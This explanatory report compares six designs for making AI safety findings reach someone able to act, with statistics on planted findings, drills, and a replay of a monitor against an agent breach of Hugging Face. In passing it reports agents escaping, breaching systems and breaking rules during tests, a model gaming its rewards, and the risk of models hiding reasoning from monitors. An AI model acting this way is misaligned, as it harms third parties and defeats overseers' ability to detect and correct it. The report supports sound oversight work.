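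The review made 12 recommendations. The reviewers wanted safety assessments to start from the whole aircraft, including how pilots would respond to a fault, and they wanted the FAA to have enough specialists to oversee the work it delegated. They also saw signs that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had been under undue pressure, so they wanted those employees to be able to speak openly to the agency without fear of punishment.

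The reviewers studied the approval process, not the causes of the crashes, so their report can't prove that a joined-up assessment would have saved lives. The FAA could also refuse to approve an aircraft, a power that no outside evaluator has over an AI model. But the work was divided much as it was among Heron's testers, each of whom could do a good job on one risk while nobody examined the whole agent. Six designs are meant to prevent this, and each has its own problems.

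### One owner who can stop the work

A developer can give one executive the right to stop any training run, test or release, and send every unanswered finding to that person. On the Heron map, these rights belong to different people at different stages. If a complaint about Heron casts doubt on a test of the next version, Farah can switch off the product and Osei can stop the test, but nobody can do both. A single executive with both rights can, so findings no longer get stuck with someone who lacks the power to act.

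Anthropic has shown that a company working this way can take steps that an outside evaluator could hardly order. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

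However, Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where its models had been breaking into real systems since January. Anthropic could have stopped those tests at any time but didn't know there was a reason to. Concentrating power in one owner speeds up the response but doesn't make anyone look in more places, and the whole company may miss what the owner overlooks. The owner also works for the people who want to launch. At a minimum, the owner needs a deputy with the same powers and a direct line to the board.

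According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. In August, OpenAI had still not finished its rules on who may pause or restart work.

### A lead assessor for all the outside tests

A developer could instead appoint one outside organisation to take responsibility for all the outside testing, as the lead partner does in a group audit. This lead assessor would decide which laboratories test what, check that they all had the right version, read their full reports and write a single judgement about the whole system. This would address the failure on the 737 MAX, where the relevant information existed but nobody was required to put it together.

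At present, the developer usually coordinates outside oversight. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated external tests in areas including long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Its embedded assessments are set up the same way. If Apollo Research found that training had rewarded a model for undermining its controls, Transluce found that OpenAI's tests rarely caught deception, and METR found a gap in the monitors, each result would be worrying. Together they would mean that a model had learned to misbehave in a way that neither the tests nor the monitors would detect. OpenAI could connect these findings, but none of the announced roles requires an outsider to do so.

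Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent company is suing OpenAI.) A lead assessor could instead negotiate one set of terms for everyone.

There is no direct evidence yet that putting a lead assessor in charge of every test at a company would mean fewer lost findings. The nearest existing example is METR's pilot study of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, but METR worked across all four companies rather than taking charge of every test at one.

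The design has predictable drawbacks. If the lead assessor doesn't think of a risk, perhaps none of the laboratories will test for it. Waiting for every laboratory to finish could also cause delays. If four laboratories each have an independent 90% chance of finishing by the deadline, the chance that all four do is 66%. Finally, the developer would choose the lead assessor, which might soften its conclusions to keep a valuable contract. A fixed term, such as three years without renewal, would reduce that temptation.

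### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outsiders can ask only for evidence they know about, while an embedded evaluator can come across a problem in a meeting or a training log months before release. Embedding evaluators therefore helps mainly with findings that would otherwise never leave the company.

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access, but they have since taken different approaches. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the first, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require some redactions. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that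 both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

OpenAI's pilots are more limited. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model of this kind did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The public might therefore never learn what Transluce finds about a similar model. OpenAI's board committee will, because it receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take a dispute to the committee directly. Other developers could easily copy this arrangement, which gets the full findings to people who outrank the managers they may embarrass.

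Rules about talking to staff can block a handoff at the start. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Even then, according to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

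One reason for such rules is that a remark in a corridor may be wrong or reveal something irrelevant and confidential. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But an engineer who is afraid of the company is unlikely to want it involved from the start. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

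Capture, in which overseers come to share the interests or outlook of the people they oversee, is the main danger of embedding. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can become too deferential. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

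Evaluators are more likely to be captured when the developer pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argues against being both evaluator and business partner. METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem because they don't take payment from developers for these assessments, but they still depend on the developers for access.

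Confidentiality can also stop evaluators from warning one company about a fault they found at another. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. If that team found a fault that OpenAI's models probably shared, it might be unable to tell the METR staff at OpenAI. Irregular, by contrast, could warn its other clients within days. Embedded evaluators need an agreed exception to confidentiality for urgent dangers, which would let them share only what the other developer must check.

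### A public body that coordinates testing

A government body could collect results from every developer and laboratory, notice which risks nobody had tested, and warn everyone when it found a common fault. It would have been well placed to connect the four sets of break-ins during Irregular's tests.

The United States planned something narrower in early 2025. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that developers could have the company test a model once, using methods developed jointly with the US institute, and share the results with a network of government institutes. This would save each country from repeating the work, but one flawed test could mislead them all. Sharing was voluntary, so a developer could keep a bad result to itself.

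In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, so an evaluator chosen by a government became partly owned by a developer whose models it might have to judge. A public body that relies on contractors needs the right to replace one immediately when its ownership changes.

Existing government institutes have the expertise to coordinate but little power to demand results. AISI and its American counterpart helped Anthropic through several rounds of repairs, yet Anthropic could leave AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. A coordinator can't notice gaps in the testing of a model it hasn't heard about. Staff shortages would also cause delays if every finding had to pass through one office, so laboratories should be able to warn developers directly and send the coordinator a copy.

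### A safety case tied to a findings log

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The main claim depends on smaller claims, and each of those depends on evidence and assumptions that a reviewer can check. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI covers four claims that could form part of one:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to undermine its controls.
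- Demanding tests did not provoke it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Writing the argument down shows how much the third claim depends on the fourth. If the model could hide its reasoning from the monitors, an absence of recorded attempts would be much weaker evidence. A gap in the monitors therefore affects both claims, even if the team that found it was asked about only one.

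A safety case can't do this if findings never reach it. The developer should keep a common log in which each entry lists a finding, its owner and the claims it affects. In March, Heron's safety case might have included the claim that Heron changes files outside the chosen folder only with the user's consent. The evidence was the 120 successful tasks, and one assumption was that users read Heron's requests for consent. When a customer lost a year of invoices in May, the log entry would have marked that assumption as false. Chen, Reyes and Marsh would all have seen immediately that the claim no longer had support.

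The written argument also gives outsiders something to challenge. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automating its own AI research was low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Part of the case relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Neither weakness would have been visible in a list of test scores. In an earlier review, METR received the unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's staff. This lets a reviewer see where insiders disagreed, but it may prime them to look for the same faults.

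A safety case can become a way of proving what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paper exercise. The contractor handed over the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open, and the Ministry of Defence's team and its independent adviser failed to stop this. If the log had automatically withdrawn every claim that had an open hazard, the unfinished work would have been hard to miss.

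OpenAI proposed safety cases for training frontier models in September 2026. Its November announcement describes the embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases, and Transluce's staff will be able to read some of the documentation. OpenAI has therefore begun to put the proposal into practice, but when a developer writes its own safety case, someone outside still needs to look for missing claims. Transluce or a lead assessor could also write a case that the system is dangerous before reading the developer's case.

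### An audit that the law requires

Every arrangement so far depends on the developer being willing to take part. A legal duty to take part would still apply if the developer changed its mind, and it could give the auditor a right to see the findings log. It addresses cases where responsibility is lost because a company doesn't let anyone look.

American developers have made promises that come close. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its pilot of embedded assessments as partly fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly do, but that they fall short of Sam Altman's more specific promise of stronger access, made two weeks before the accord.

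In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that chose to apply. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them, but it would not itself have required any developer to have an audit. In the EU, companies that sign the optional Code of Practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

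These measures use similar words for very different duties. Anyone reading them, or Illinois's SB 315, should check who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the audit covers models that a company uses only internally, who receives the full report, and what must happen if the auditor finds a serious fault. If an audit ends with a report to the chief executive, the fault may go uncorrected.

Experience with an earlier law suggests that the wording that sets a law's scope can matter more than the duty it imposes. Since July 2023, employers in New York City who use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent audit for bias every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their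 tools fall under it.

Audits are also slow. A yearly audit might reach a problem eleven months after a tester found it, by which time the model might no longer be on sale. If every auditor follows the same official checklist, they may all miss a danger that isn't on it. The law is therefore better for guaranteeing access and checking that the other arrangements work than for handling urgent findings.

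### The six designs side by side

| Design | Loss it prevents | Weakness it adds | Best available evidence | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal owner who can stop work | A finding reaches someone without the power to act | One person's blind spot or absence affects everything | Anthropic's pauses worked quickly but missed outside tests | In practice in part |
| Lead assessor | Nobody combines the outside results | Shared blind spots, delay, dependence on one contract | The 737 MAX review; nothing direct from AI | Not in use for all tests at one developer |
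| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders don't know what to ask for | Capture, and secrecy between companies | METR's access at Anthropic; limits at OpenAI | Promised by both, broader in practice at Anthropic |
| Coordinating public body | Each developer learns of a common fault alone | A bottleneck, and one test that misleads everyone | Government testers helped with repairs but lacked guaranteed access | Voluntary testing, no full coordination |
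| Safety case with findings log | A finding contradicts an argument without anyone noticing | An argument written to reassure | METR's review of Anthropic's case; the Nimrod | Safety cases under way at OpenAI |
| Legally required audit | A developer refuses to let anyone look | Delay and box-ticking | Few published audits in New York City | Voluntary accord and code, and state proposals with varying duties |

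A developer can start with the internal owner and the findings log, because it can set up both without anyone's permission and the other designs work better with them in place. A lead assessor makes sense once several laboratories test the same model. Embedded evaluators are most useful for models that the public never sees. A legal duty matters most for developers that would do none of this voluntarily, so companies that have already invited outsiders in are a poor guide to whether one is needed.

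### How many planted findings are enough?

Any of these designs can look convincing on paper. One way to test it is to plant invented but realistic findings at different points and count how many reach their owners. Suppose that Heron's developer plants 30 and all 30 arrive. If the true chance of losing a finding is *p*, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest loss rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that gives a perfect score only 5% of the time:

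$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$$

If none of the 30 planted findings is lost, the upper limit on the developer's loss rate is about 9.5%, so it could still be losing nearly one finding in ten. With 300 planted findings and no losses, the limit falls to about 1%. When there are no losses, dividing 3 by the number of findings gives a quick estimate of the limit. If one of the 30 is lost, the limit rises to about 15%.

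These figures assume that the planted findings are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty reports sent to the same manager in one quiet week are closer to one test than to 30. If the developer instead sends 10 reports each through the laboratory, the monitors and customer support, and none are lost, the loss rate on any one route could still be as high as about 26%. The average loss rate across routes can also be low even when one route loses most of its reports.

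At two a week, planting 300 findings for people to investigate would take almost three years and waste a lot of their time. Automated probes can test part of the chain much more often, and OpenAI is adding some that regularly test whether its controls work. One probe a day would test the step from the monitor to the person on call 300 times in ten months. A developer could then save its planted findings for the steps where someone has to understand a problem and persuade someone else to act.

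The invented findings should include some that could easily get lost, since a clear report of a serious flaw, addressed to the right person, will probably arrive. It's more informative to send a vague complaint to customer support, or to have an evaluator mention a problem that another team is responsible for. Some findings should contradict an earlier conclusion or threaten a launch date, because people have a reason not to pass those on.

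### Drills, and what to measure

A planted finding tests only whether information arrives. To test whether Kim can stop Heron at three on a Sunday morning, the developer needs an unannounced drill. Someone outside the response team, perhaps in internal audit, triggers a realistic alert on a copy of the system and records what happens. That person keeps a sealed list of drills and ends each one before it can affect a customer or reach a government office.

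Drills can do harm if staff start to dismiss real alerts as exercises. The safest rule is to treat every alert as real until the person with the list says otherwise. Drills should sometimes include an obstacle, such as Farah's phone being off or the automatic stop failing, as it did at OpenAI in September. Otherwise, they will mostly reward people for following the plan.

*Time to owner* is the time from when someone first notices a problem until the person who must deal with it knows about it. Starting the clock at the first formal report would miss the delay before anyone writes that report. The measure also has to count findings that never arrive. If 15 of 20 planted findings reach their owners in about two hours and the other five disappear, reporting an average of two hours would be misleading because it leaves out the lost five. It is more honest to report that 75% arrived within a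 day.

The *share closed after retest* counts a finding as closed only when someone other than the repairer has confirmed the repair. If a developer has closed 36 of 40 findings but only 22 of the repairs have been confirmed this way, the share is 55%, not 90%. The jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 would have counted as open, because AISI couldn't verify the final version. The developer should also report how many findings it rejected or moved to a lower severity.

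Publication rules can affect these measures. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That can protect users, but the period needs a fixed end, because otherwise a finding may stay both unfixed and unpublished.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have raised the alarm in time?

A developer can also replay a past incident by giving its current monitors and staff the original evidence in the order it appeared and recording when they would have acted. OpenAI claims its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

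OpenAI's timeline makes this plausible. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. If the breach began then, the monitor had to page someone before 04:38 on 10 July, which was Thursday evening in San Francisco. By then the agents had been breaking the rules for more than 52 hours, so the monitor had plenty to detect. Staff who followed the new 30-minute rule could have paused the tests almost a day before the breach.

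But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. People who design a monitor with a particular attack in mind are likely to make one that catches it, even if they never deliberately tune the monitor to transcripts of the attack. The same monitor may do much worse against an attack that looks different. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

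The claim also needs a figure for false alarms. A useless monitor that pages someone at random once a day on average would have had an 89% chance of paging someone during those 52 hours. At one page a week, the chance would be 27%. OpenAI means a page about the agents' real activity, which is much better than a random one, but an oversensitive monitor would also catch that activity while burying it among other alerts. Without knowing how often the system pages staff in an ordinary week, outsiders can't tell whether anyone would have taken this page seriously.

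A page sent a day earlier might not have been enough either. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue.

The 20 September incident is a fairer test of the monitor, because OpenAI made its claim in August, before it could have known what the agent would do. The monitor caught the escape quickly, but the run went on for more than two hours after a person had seen the alert. One case can't establish a detection rate, but this one supports OpenAI's confidence in its monitor much more than its confidence in what happens after an alert.

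OpenAI could make the replay more convincing by fixing the monitor's settings first, then running the monitor on several weeks of ordinary activity with incidents from other companies mixed in. Outsiders such as METR could choose the incidents and keep them secret until the test. They could also show the alerts to on-call staff at a developer that wasn't involved, without revealing what happened later, and ask whether those staff would stop the run. OpenAI would then publish when the monitor first paged someone, how many false pages it sent and how many of the staff chose to stop the run.

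Developers would need to repeat the exercise as their models improve, because a monitor that catches July's agents in a replay may not catch those from the following January. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that agents would be "much more capable in six months".
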